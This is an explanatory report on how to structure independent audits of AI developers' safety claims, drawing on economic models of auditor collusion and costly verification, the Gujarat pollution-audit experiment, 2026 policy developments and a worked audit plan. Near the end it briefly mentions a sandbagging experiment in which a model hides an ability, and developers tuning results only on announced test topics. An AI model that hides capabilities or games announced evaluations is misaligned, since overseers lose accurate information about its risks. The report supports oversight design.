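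Some auditors would refuse any bribe, but a regulator can't tell which. Kofman and Lawarree (1996), in *On the optimality of allowing collusion*, note that preventing collusion then means rewarding honest and dishonest auditors alike for turning down a bribe. Tolerating a few dishonest auditors can be cheaper. If one auditor in ten is dishonest and auditors are assigned by lottery, the chance of detecting a false report falls by a tenth, say from 80% to 72%. It falls to zero if the developer picks its own auditor and knows which ones are dishonest.

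An auditor can also agree in advance not to look for problems. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from misreporting what the auditor has already found. In an AI audit, it might mean leaving a test that could embarrass the developer out of the agreed scope. Nobody then has to lie, and a reviewer who reads the auditor's files will find no suppressed result.

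### Environmental audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that different rules can make auditors more honest comes from a two-year experiment with private environmental audits in Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the results. The same team tested extra pollution inspections there.

Since 1996, certain highly polluting plants in the state have had to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution in three seasons of the year and reports to the plant and the regulator. An auditor could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its licence for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. At that price, auditors were probably inventing many of the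 readings.

The researchers and the regulator changed the rules for a random half of the 473 eligible plants around two large cities. They randomly assigned an auditor to each plant in that half and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the original visit. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely its readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

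Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at plants under the old rules, whose auditors had no reason to expect the checks. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limit.

| Rules | According to the auditor | According to the repeat measurement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 85% | 56% | 29 points |
| Random assignment, central pay, repeat measurements | 67% | 62% | 5 points |

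The new rules thus eliminated about 80% of the false reports of compliance. For airborne particles, auditors under the old rules reported 93% of plants as within the limit, but the engineers found 59% over it. These auditors put 73% of plants just below the limit, where a reading is unlikely to attract attention. The new rules cut that share to 39%, but the engineers found only 14% of plants in that range, so some auditors were evidently still making up results.

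Several audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore can't explain the improvement.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly by reducing water pollution. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. The average depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the effect. Duflo and colleagues put the gross cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and its benefit at $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

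The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. When pay for accuracy began, the pollution reported by auditors under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. The bonus probably helped, but all of these auditors became eligible for it at once, so another change at the same time could have caused the increase. The researchers argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor that relies on plants for work still benefits from a reputation for leniency even if someone repeats its measurements, and an auditor that nobody checks can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately.

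### What an AI regulator could copy

The number of auditors is less of an obstacle to a lottery than it seems, since Gujarat had 42 active audit firms in the first year and AI has a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide. But AI evaluators specialise, and perhaps three could competently test whether a new model can help with biological weapons. A lottery among three still stops the developer from picking the friendliest, though the developer could try to stay on good terms with all of them. A regulator would also hesitate to bar one of the three for poor work.

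Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in concentrated markets have stronger reasons to protect their reputations. They add that, in recent American experience, even very high concentration was not enough to keep reports reliable without oversight. They think assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business.

Secrecy is a bigger difference. A regulator can send any licensed auditor to measure a chimney's emissions, but a developer has good reason to object if random assignment gives an evaluator it doesn't know access to an unreleased model. The regulator could vet evaluators' security and staff in advance and select at random only from those that pass. A developer could still object to an evaluator over a specific conflict of interest, such as a contract with a rival, but could not name a replacement.

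Repeat measurements are in one respect easier for AI than for factory emissions. Emissions can change in ten days, whereas a saved version of a model stays the same, so a reviewer can rerun a test on it and allow only for random variation. This works for scores, but when the auditor has to judge whether a model is dangerous, repeating a measurement cannot establish the right answer. A bonus for agreeing with another evaluator would reward the auditor for guessing what the other will say, which is the problem that Pei and Strulovici's scheme tries to solve. It seems best to pay for accuracy only where a rerun can measure it.

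The plants cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them. An honest audit of an AI model would have less effect as long as the company itself decides whether to release the model.

### Bounties and retainers

A government that can't tell good auditors from bad ones might prefer to pay only for results, with a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. The evaluator's $10 million reward for a successful challenge was such a bounty. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) argues that bounties can prevent a market for good auditing from forming.

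The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. An auditor can give up one unit of profit to invest in good methods, which catch 60% of unsafe companies in the main examples, or keep the money and catch none. Companies race to develop a new capability, and skipping safety work makes them faster but risks a disaster. They know how good their auditor is before they choose whether to be safe. The government doesn't know this, but it can require every company to be audited. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. Over time, auditors and companies copy whichever of their peers do best.

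The alternative to a bounty is a retainer that every auditor receives but must return if it missed unsafe conduct. The table shows an auditor's profit under each scheme when the payment is 1.2 units.

| What companies do | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Retainer, good auditor | Retainer, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always act safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never act safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
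| Act safely only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

With a bounty, a good auditor deters companies from cutting corners, so it has nobody to catch and loses money. It then stops investing in good methods, and the companies go back to cutting corners. With a retainer, a good auditor comes out ahead in the case that matters most, when companies behave only because the auditor is good. The retainer must exceed the extra cost of good methods, which is one unit here.

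The retainer can also fail. If companies are safe whatever the auditor does, a poor auditor earns one unit more than a good one, so auditors become complacent and unsafe conduct can return. In the simulations, many but not all auditors invest when this would benefit society. Bova finds that adding a bounty weakens the retainer's effect. A bounty may also tempt auditors to exaggerate what they find.

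A developer plausibly knows more about its auditor than the government does, since it watches the auditor work. The assumption that the government eventually learns what the auditor missed is harder to accept. Bova would have the government monitor AI incidents, but evidence of a rare catastrophic danger may not appear until far too late. Random repeat audits, as in Gujarat, seem a better way to decide when an auditor must return its retainer. The benefits also shrink when the model has ten AI companies instead of 50, and probably fewer than ten companies are building the most capable systems. A small nonprofit might also decline to take part if one mistake could cost it most of its income.

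### Who should hire the auditor

Developers currently choose their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for licensed verifiers, told CNBC that evaluators who depend on large AI companies for revenue might "start rubber-stamping stuff".

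There are serious arguments for keeping audit contracts voluntary. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists to satisfy a law, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. An AI auditor also needs more cooperation than someone measuring smoke, because the developer's staff have to explain the test software and supply a version of the model that does not refuse requests. Most of the expertise is also in and around the companies. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that anyone with the right skills has probably encountered the people they would be assessing.

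This is a good argument for letting developers invite extra evaluators, but a weaker one for letting them choose the auditor whose report decides a release. In Gujarat, auditors offered to audit more plants than were in the lottery, presumably because the fee covered the work. A developer that needs approval also has a reason to cooperate with an auditor it didn't choose.

A pooled fund would keep the auditor's income from depending on any one client. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading company contribute 0.05% of what it invests in developing general-purpose AI, or roughly $10–50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay the assessors. Even $10 million would cover at least 16 of the limited audits that Brundage and colleagues describe. But if contributions are voluntary,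 a handful of companies could threaten to withdraw them, giving the fund's managers the same reason to avoid offending those companies as evaluators have now. A compulsory levy would be safer, but under either arrangement the auditor would depend on the developer for access as much as before.

A public body could draw an auditor from a vetted list and pay it from the levy, as in Gujarat. The auditor would then want to impress whoever runs the list. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), expect publicly appointed auditors to care about quality for this reason, but warn that public tendering is inflexible. That could be a problem when an evaluator gets only days with a model.

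The government could also do the testing itself. Stein and colleagues compare audits in nine settings, including aviation, medical software and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tend to do more of the work where accidents would harm outsiders, claims are expensive to verify and the information is sensitive. Stein and colleagues therefore want government staff directly involved in safety-critical tests that require deep access to a model, with private auditors handling most other work under public oversight. They estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees for this. Their comparison shows how governments have divided the work, but doesn't directly measure which divisions are most effective.

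In Bova's model, a government regulator with the same detection rate as a good auditor deters more unsafe conduct than private auditors do, because it never stops investing. That constant investment also slows down companies whose work carries little risk. Bova counts this heavily against direct regulation, but finds that overregulation is no longer an important concern once AI can do enough harm to outsiders. The model therefore gives little reason to avoid a government evaluator for the most dangerous capabilities.

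An embedded evaluator can examine internal models and watch decisions being made, which a visitor can't do in five days. But embedding also creates the kind of long relationship that Tirole warns about, and a company that volunteered for it can usually end it. In September 2026, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter asking companies to give several outside groups the same access as their own safety staff, and to let those groups decide what to publish. With several groups inside, if a company keeps one quiet by doing it a favour, the others can still speak out. Koivula and Tlaie would rotate assessors after a set period, although some of what the assessors had learned about the company would be lost.

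AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. Insurers lose money when they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to want accurate audits. This should work best for ordinary accidents. Koivula and Tlaie point out that AI risks can be systemic and global, and no insurer can pay for a catastrophe that exceeds its capital.

Whoever hires the auditors, someone has to inspect their work. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage suggests an AI equivalent of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after Enron's collapse to audit financial auditors. The AI body could pay higher salaries than the government and would have the power to fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. Brundage's own institute, AVERI, also has ties to the industry it wants audited. It gets some of its money from employees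 and former employees of leading AI companies, though no donor provides a majority.

When the decision to release a model depends on a claim, the evidence best supports having a public body assign the auditor at random, paying the auditor from a levy, and repeating a sample of the audits. Embedded evaluators are better suited to finding problems that no claim mentions.

### Laws and promises in late 2026

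At the end of September 2026, NPR reported that no law yet required developers to use third-party evaluators. California had just passed one law setting standards for independent verification organisations (private bodies that check AI companies against safety criteria) and another creating a state register of AI auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom also gave a group of experts until November to recommend whether the most powerful developers should have to accept embedded evaluators, and whether the state should define an adequate audit. Connecticut has gone further in one respect. Its pilot lets the state approve up to five verification organisations, whose certificates would help a company defend itself in court.

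The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed verification organisations, which would audit how the companies manage risk and report to federal overseers. Fathom helped draft the bill, and OpenAI has said it supports the provision on verifiers. AI Frontiers objects that under laws of this kind, developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Licensing sets a minimum standard, but a developer could still choose the most lenient licensed verifier.

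The European Union has stronger powers under the AI Act. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million, more than the largest fine in the examples. The Commission must give the provider a hearing before imposing a fine, and the provider can then go to court. These powers are for investigations, not routine audits of every model. For routine checks, the EU relies on a voluntary code of practice, which sets out when signatories need an independent assessment.

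The White House accord of September 2026 is weaker. Executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The one-page document, which President Trump called "morally binding", does not specify who pays the evaluators, what they can see, or who they report to.

Anthropic and OpenAI separately pledged to embed evaluators. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also has a contract to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR notes that neither company addressed the potential conflict of interest in its press release. METR and other nonprofits planned to fund their own work at Anthropic.

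METR also took no payment when two of its employees and a contractor investigated the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI's request and published a report. This removed the most obvious conflict of interest, but OpenAI still chose the investigators and controlled their access. METR also still had to consider how the report could affect its access to future models.

| Arrangement | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | Who gets the findings |
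|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developer, from licensed organisations | Developer | Federal overseers |
| Evaluation under the EU's AI Act | European Commission | Presumably the Commission | European Commission |
| White House accord | Developer | Not settled | Not settled |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | No common standard |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic and METR, by agreement | METR | No common standard |
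| METR's review of the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | METR | The public |

The American arrangements are too new to have an established procedure for contesting a finding. A developer that picks its own evaluator has an informal remedy, since it can pick someone else next time. If a public body chose the evaluator, the developer would lose that remedy and would have a stronger claim to a formal challenge, settled by full verification.

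### What employees may tell an evaluator

In October 2026, CNBC reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees. A spokesperson said they had violated company policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He feared that OpenAI would cut corners on safety as a result. OpenAI disputed this account and said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalising contracts with them.

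Both accounts could be partly true, because an employee can break a confidentiality rule by telling an evaluator something the evaluator needs to know. The evaluator's contract should specify what employees may discuss, with whom, and through which channel, and should forbid the company from punishing anyone who stays within those terms. Koivula and Tlaie propose a protected channel for assessors to report interference, with sanctions for companies that retaliate. Employees need the same protection, since an evaluator may have no other way to learn which tests the company dropped.

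## Dividing a limited budget among claims, with a worked audit plan

Even a well-chosen auditor with good access can't check everything a developer claims. Before spending money on a claim, the auditor should ask what the regulator would do if it were false. Suppose the regulator will allow a release if the model completes fewer than 40% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer reports 15%. The regulator would make the same decision if the true figure were 25%, so the auditor needs only enough evidence to rule out a figure of 40% or higher. If the regulator will refuse the release anyway because of another result, the hacking claim isn't worth checking.

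### Checking only the claims that decide the outcome

Erlanson and Kleiner (2020), in *Costly verification in collective decisions*, turn this idea into a complete rule. A decision-maker chooses between a new policy and the status quo, and several parties each know something about how much good or harm the policy would do. The decision-maker can't pay or fine anyone but can, at a fixed cost, learn what a party knows. Each party votes for or against the policy and can back its vote with a specific claim. A vote without a claim gets a weight set in advance. A specific claim gets its stated value, less the cost of checking it. The decision-maker adopts the policy if the weights add up to more than zero.

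It then verifies only decisive claims. A claim is decisive if the party that made it got the outcome it wanted and would not have got it with a bare vote. In this example, the policy is approval of a model and the figures are in millions of dollars.

| Party | Claimed value of approval | Cost of checking | Counts as | Default weight | Total if the default replaces the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
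| Developer | +12 | 3 | +9 | +3 | −2 |
| Outside tester | −7 | 2 | −5 | −4 | +5 |

The total is +4, so the regulator approves the model. With a bare vote from the developer, the total would have been −2, so the regulator has to verify the developer's claim. It can leave the tester's claim unchecked, because the tester would have gained nothing by exaggerating. If the developer's claim turns out to be false, the regulator refuses the model, as it would have if the developer had only voted, so the developer gains nothing by lying, even without a fine.

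The claims are discounted because the regulator must pay to check the winning side's claim. Suppose the developer had claimed 9.5 instead of 12. Approval would then be worth 9.5 − 7 − 3, or −0.5, after the cost of checking the developer. Refusal would be worth −2, because the regulator would have to check the tester. Approval is the smaller loss, and the discounted total of 6.5 − 5 correctly favours it.

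With two parties, Erlanson and Kleiner set each party's default so that its counted values have the same average as its true values. The developer's default of 3 is right if its true value is equally likely to be 0 or 12, because the counted values, 3 and 9, also average 6. If checking the developer cost 4 instead of 3, its default would rise to 4. So a party whose claims are more expensive to check gets more credit for a bare vote, and the regulator checks it less often.

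Erlanson and Kleiner apply this to the European Commission's merger reviews, where companies claim that merging will make them more efficient. They suggest that the Commission assume a standard efficiency gain even without supporting documents, discount claims that are expensive to verify, and work out which claims are decisive before investigating any of them.

The rule needs to change if checks can miss a lie. A developer with a weak case then has nothing to lose by exaggerating, since the worst outcome is the refusal it would have got anyway. The regulator must therefore sometimes check parties that would have won with a bare vote, because they have something to lose. It must also discount claims more heavily. If a check exposes 80% of lies, the discount on the developer's claim rises from 3 to 3.75.

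### When one developer makes several claims

This model assumes each party has one piece of information, but a developer usually makes several claims about the same AI system. Suppose the regulator will allow a release if the system is poor at hacking or if its safeguards are strong, and the developer claims both. Neither claim is decisive, because the other would be enough to allow the release. An auditor that applied the rule to each claim separately would therefore verify neither, and the developer would get its release even if both were false. The auditor should instead ask what would happen if all of one party's claims were false.

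One check is then enough, because the developer gains by lying only if both claims are false, and in that case the auditor will find a false claim whichever one it checks. If the regulator instead requires both claims to be true, a single false claim matters, and an auditor that checks one at random will miss it half the time.

Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, study a similar problem, in which a receiver can verify only one of several facts that a sender reports. They show that the receiver can often learn all the facts by choosing at random which one to verify. This works when the sender's payoff is submodular, meaning that a better result on one fact is worth less to the sender if the others are already good. It fails when the payoff is strictly supermodular, meaning that good results reinforce each other. A release rule that accepts either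 claim resembles the submodular case, and one that requires every claim resembles the supermodular case. A regulator can therefore save on checks by writing its release rule to accept either claim, though it should not do this where it needs both.

If every claim has to be true and there is time to check them one at a time, the auditor should start with the claim that has the highest chance of failing per dollar spent checking it. Suppose a hacking check costs $300,000 and has a 20% chance of finding a failure, which would end the audit, while a biology check costs $400,000 and has a 10% chance. Starting with hacking costs $620,000 on average, and starting with biology costs $670,000.

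### Several developers competing for one review

Sometimes the regulator has to choose between developers. Suppose a government testing institute can examine one more model this quarter, and three developers want the slot because they can't launch without a review. Each knows how valuable an early review of its model would be to the public, but each will say the value is high whether or not it is.

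Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014), in *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, find the best rule for giving one slot to one of several applicants when nobody can pay for it. The institute names a favoured applicant and a threshold in advance. It then calculates each applicant's net claim, which is the claimed value minus the cost of checking it. If no other applicant's net claim is above the threshold, the favoured applicant gets the slot without a check. Otherwise, the institute checks the applicant with the highest net claim, who may be the favoured one, and gives that applicant the slot if the claim is true.

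Nobody gains by lying under this rule, because the favoured applicant can't affect whether a rival passes the threshold, and anyone who wins because of a high claim faces a check.

The threshold is the point at which the institute is indifferent between giving the favoured applicant the slot unchecked and starting to check. In this example, values are in millions of dollars, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range.

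| Developer | Value of an early review | Cost of checking | Threshold if favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 to 12 | 1 | 7 |
| B | 0 to 12 | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 2 to 10 | 1 | 5 |

Giving A the slot unchecked is worth 8 on average. If a rival's net claim is exactly 7, the institute can instead take the higher of 7 and A's net value. Half the time A's net value is below 7, so the institute gets 7. The other half of the time A's net value averages 9, so this option is also worth 8 on average.

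The institute should favour A, the developer with the highest threshold. If B then claims 8, its net claim is 6.5 and A gets the slot unchecked, even if A's review is worth only 4. If B claims 9, its net claim is 7.5 and the institute starts checking. In general, an applicant is a better choice to favour if its claim is expensive to check, its review is likely to be valuable, or that value is fairly predictable.

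The institute may not know the odds, so Bayrak, Koçyiğit and colleagues (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, look for rules that do best in the worst case. If the institute knows only the range of each applicant's value, it should favour the applicant with the highest minimum and use that minimum as the threshold. That applicant is still A, but the threshold falls to 4. Suppose the institute also knows that A's average is at least 7, and that this is the highest guaranteed average of any applicant. The threshold is then 7 if the applicants' values are independent, but 12, A's maximum, if they might be related, because A could be at its most valuable whenever a rival is too. With a threshold of 12, B and C could never win. Checking costs don't affect any of these choices.

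An institute with several places to fill may be able to check fewer applicants than it has places. Erlanson and Kleiner (2024) study this case in *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification*. Under the best rule in their model, the institute gives some places to the applicants with the strongest claims, checks as many of those winners as it can, chosen at random, and distributes the other places by lottery. The lottery gives applicants with weak claims a reason to be honest. But they will lie if they learn that strong applicants will take every place, so the institute should keep the number of strong claims secret.

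In other cases, an applicant's lie can be discovered only after the award, for example once the review has begun, and the penalty is limited. *Optimal Allocation With Ex Post Verification And Limited Penalties* (2017) shows that with many applicants, it is best to draw the winner at random from a shortlist of everyone above a threshold and some of those below it.

These rules suit review slots, grants of public computing time, and contracts for a single supplier. Most release decisions are different because the regulator can approve every model or none. The favoured-agent rule might approve an unchecked model because its rivals made weaker claims, even though that doesn't make the model safe.

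### A plan for one release

The figures in this plan are invented for illustration. A developer wants to sell a new model to the public, and the regulator has $1.5 million to check three claims, one each about biology, cyber and safeguards. If the biology claim is false, the regulator will refuse any release. If it is true but the other two are both false, only vetted customers may use the model. If the biology claim and at least one of the others are true, the developer may release the model to everyone. A public release is worth $90 million to the developer, and a release to vetted customers is worth $45 million.

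| | Biology | Cyber | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Succeeds in under 20% of 2,000 attempts | Succeeds in under 30% of 1,000 attempts | Refuses at least 95% of 2,000 dangerous prompts |
| Reported result | 12% | 26% | 97% |
| Records to read | 40 | 68 | 181 |
| Chance of a deep check | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Runs to repeat in a deep check | 150 | 970 | 670 |
| Further work in a deep check | New tasks, better tools, further training of the model | The same | Specialists try to get past the safeguards |
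| Cost of a deep check | $406,000 | $339,000 | $201,000 |
| Deposit for a challenge | $10 million | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expiry | Six months | Six months | Three months |

The developer first hands over the final model and all its test records, and publishes their fingerprints. The auditor then reads a random sample of records for each claim. For the biology claim, the developer reported 240 successes. If the true score were 20%, the model would have succeeded 400 times, so at least 160 of the 1,760 recorded failures, or 9.1%, would be false. If the auditor recognises 80% of false records, reading 40 of the recorded failures gives it a 95% chance of finding at least one false one. The other two samples must be larger because those results are closer to their thresholds. Reading all three samples costs about $36,000, at $300 for the record of a long task and $20 for a refusal.

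A public lottery then decides whether the cyber or the safeguards claim gets a deep check. One deep check is enough because the developer needs only one of the two claims to be true, and the lottery makes the developer prepare for both. The biology claim always gets a deep check, since a wrong approval could be catastrophic and no fine would undo the harm.

Each deep check starts by repeating part of the developer's test on secure hardware. The 150 biology runs are enough to tell a true 20% from the reported 12%, by the usual statistical standard. The cyber claim needs 970 runs because 26% is so close to 30%. At $40 a run, the biology runs cost $6,000 and the cyber runs about $39,000. The 670 safeguards prompts cost $1 each. The rest of the money pays for specialists: $400,000 for biology, $300,000 for cyber and $200,000 for safeguards.

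Biology gets the most because the next dollar is likely to prevent the most harm there. *Verification Required* (2026) describes a similar incentive in a persuasion game, where the receiver has a limited budget for checking claims and should spend it where a check has the highest marginal value. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the biology claim is false, and that approving the model would then do $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is $200 million, so another $100,000 is worth spending if it raises the chance of discovering the problem by at least 0.05 percentage points. If there is a 2% chance that the other two claims are both false, but the harm would be $100 million, the same $100,000 is worth spending only if it raises the chance of discovery by at least 5 percentage points.

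The auditor has 20 business days for this work. It runs the two deep checks at the same time, because waiting for the biology result before starting the other would save only about $27,000 on average if the biology claim has a 10% chance of failing. A few weeks' delay would probably cost the developer far more.

After an adverse finding, the developer receives the score and the reasons, and has ten business days to challenge the finding. If it does, a second team carries out the full verification, at about the cost of the original deep check. Challengers pay a deposit of about the amount needed to deter a developer with a one-in-ten chance of winning. After a provisional approval, outsiders have the same ten days to object, and employees can do so without paying a deposit.

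| Item | Full budget | Half budget |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts, secure access and logging | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Reading records | $36,000 | $12,000 |
| Deep check of biology | $406,000 | $406,000 |
| Deep check of cyber or safeguards (the dearer one) | $339,000 | None |
| Reserve | $569,000 | $182,000 |
| Total | $1,500,000 | $750,000 |

The reserve pays for challenges that the developer wins, since a developer that loses forfeits far more than the check costs. It also pays for a deep check of the remaining claim if the claim picked by lottery is false. It can cover a successful challenge on any one claim, but it runs short if the developer wins a challenge on biology and the claim picked by lottery is also false. If these events are independent and have chances of 5% and 10%, both happen in one release in 200 on average. Repeat audits to keep the auditor honest need separate funding.

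### Half the money

With $750,000, the regulator would do better to make its decision depend on fewer claims than to halve spending on every check. Halving would be especially risky for biology, where a cheaper check could easily miss the danger.

Under this plan's release rule, a vetted release needs only the biology claim, so the auditor can leave the other two unchecked and spend the full $406,000 on biology. A public release would need at least one more deep check. Even if the regulator dropped the lottery and always chose the safeguards claim, the cheaper of the two, the total would be about $772,000, leaving nothing for challenges.

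The reserve of $182,000 is also too small to cover a successful challenge on biology. If the regulator reviews ten releases a year on similar terms, it can pool the reserves and pay for four such challenges. That should nearly always be enough if each release has a 5% chance of one. Without pooling, a developer with a good case may have to wait for next year's money. Since a public release is worth $45 million more to the developer than a vetted one, the regulator would do better to raise the levy on developers than to keep the smaller budget.

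### When a checked claim stops being valid

The claims expire at different times because the facts behind them change at different speeds. Brundage and colleagues recommend deep reviews once or twice a year for things that change slowly, such as safety culture, another review after events such as a new release, and continuous automated monitoring of a model's day-to-day behaviour. In this plan, claims about safeguards expire first because the developer can edit a filter in an afternoon and outsiders keep finding new ways past it.

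Some changes should reopen a claim before it expires.

| Change | Claims to reopen |
|---|---|
| The developer trains the model further | All three |
| The model gets new tools or runs inside a new agent program | All three |
| Users get a much larger token budget for each task | Biology and cyber |
| Researchers find a technique that raises similar models' scores | Biology and cyber |
| The developer changes a filter or the system prompt | Safeguards |
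| Someone publishes a new way past the safeguards | Safeguards |

The auditor can reopen a claim without repeating the whole deep check. It can rerun the 670 safeguards prompts every week for about $35,000 a year, and investigate further only if the refusal rate drops by more than chance would explain. The reserve could pay for this once the deadline for challenges has passed. Rerunning old prompts won't reveal a newly discovered weakness, so the auditor should add new prompts as new attacks appear.

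The developer should have to announce relevant changes in advance. Brundage and colleagues point to aviation, where an organisation must apply to amend its certificate if a change means that it no longer meets the requirements. They also warn auditors not to overreact, and note that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in an AI model's capability should trigger a new certification. Until there is one, the regulator should list the changes that trigger a new certification in each approval. Each approval should also state what happens when a claim lapses. In this plan, if the lottery picked the safeguards claim and nobody renews it, the developer has to go back to serving only vetted customers or pay for a check of the cyber claim.

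### Signs that a scheme is failing

If no claim ever fails, the threat of checks may be keeping developers honest, or the checks may be missing their lies. A long enough record helps to tell these apart. Under the test in this plan, honest results fail about 2.5% of reruns by chance, so an auditor has about a 92% chance of seeing at least one failure in 100 independent reruns. A perfect record over that many reruns suggests that the auditor is excusing awkward results or that developers are making claims too vague to fail. The regulator can test the auditor directly by secretly altering some records, or by giving it a model with a known hidden ability, as in the sandbagging experiment.

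A lack of challenges is reassuring only if the first decisions are accurate. Developers may also file none because the deposit is too high, because the reasons for refusal are too vague for them to judge their chances, or because the regulator approves nearly everything. If every challenge succeeds, the deposit may be deterring weak challenges as intended. But it may also be deterring developers that are right but unsure, or the regulator may have stopped verifying challenges properly. To find out, the regulator can fully verify a few unchallenged refusals and review a few successful challenges.

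Another bad sign is that checks cluster where access is easy. Brundage and colleagues note that most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. An auditor can run thousands of prompts through a public chatbot and never examine the internal model that worries the company's own staff. The regulator should compare where the money went with where a false claim would do the most harm, and keep a list of the access requests the developer refused. If the developer has no good reason for a refusal, Brundage and colleagues say the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do. That removes the advantage of withholding access to an embarrassing system.

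The regulator should also be suspicious if results shift just after it announces its test plans. Suppose a model's success rate on the announced biology topics falls from 25% to 12% between two versions, while its rate on similar unannounced topics falls from 25% to 24%. The developer has probably fixed only what it expected the auditor to examine, so the lower score is weak evidence of a similar drop across biology in general. The auditor should keep some topics unannounced for this comparison and run the test where the developer can't watch.
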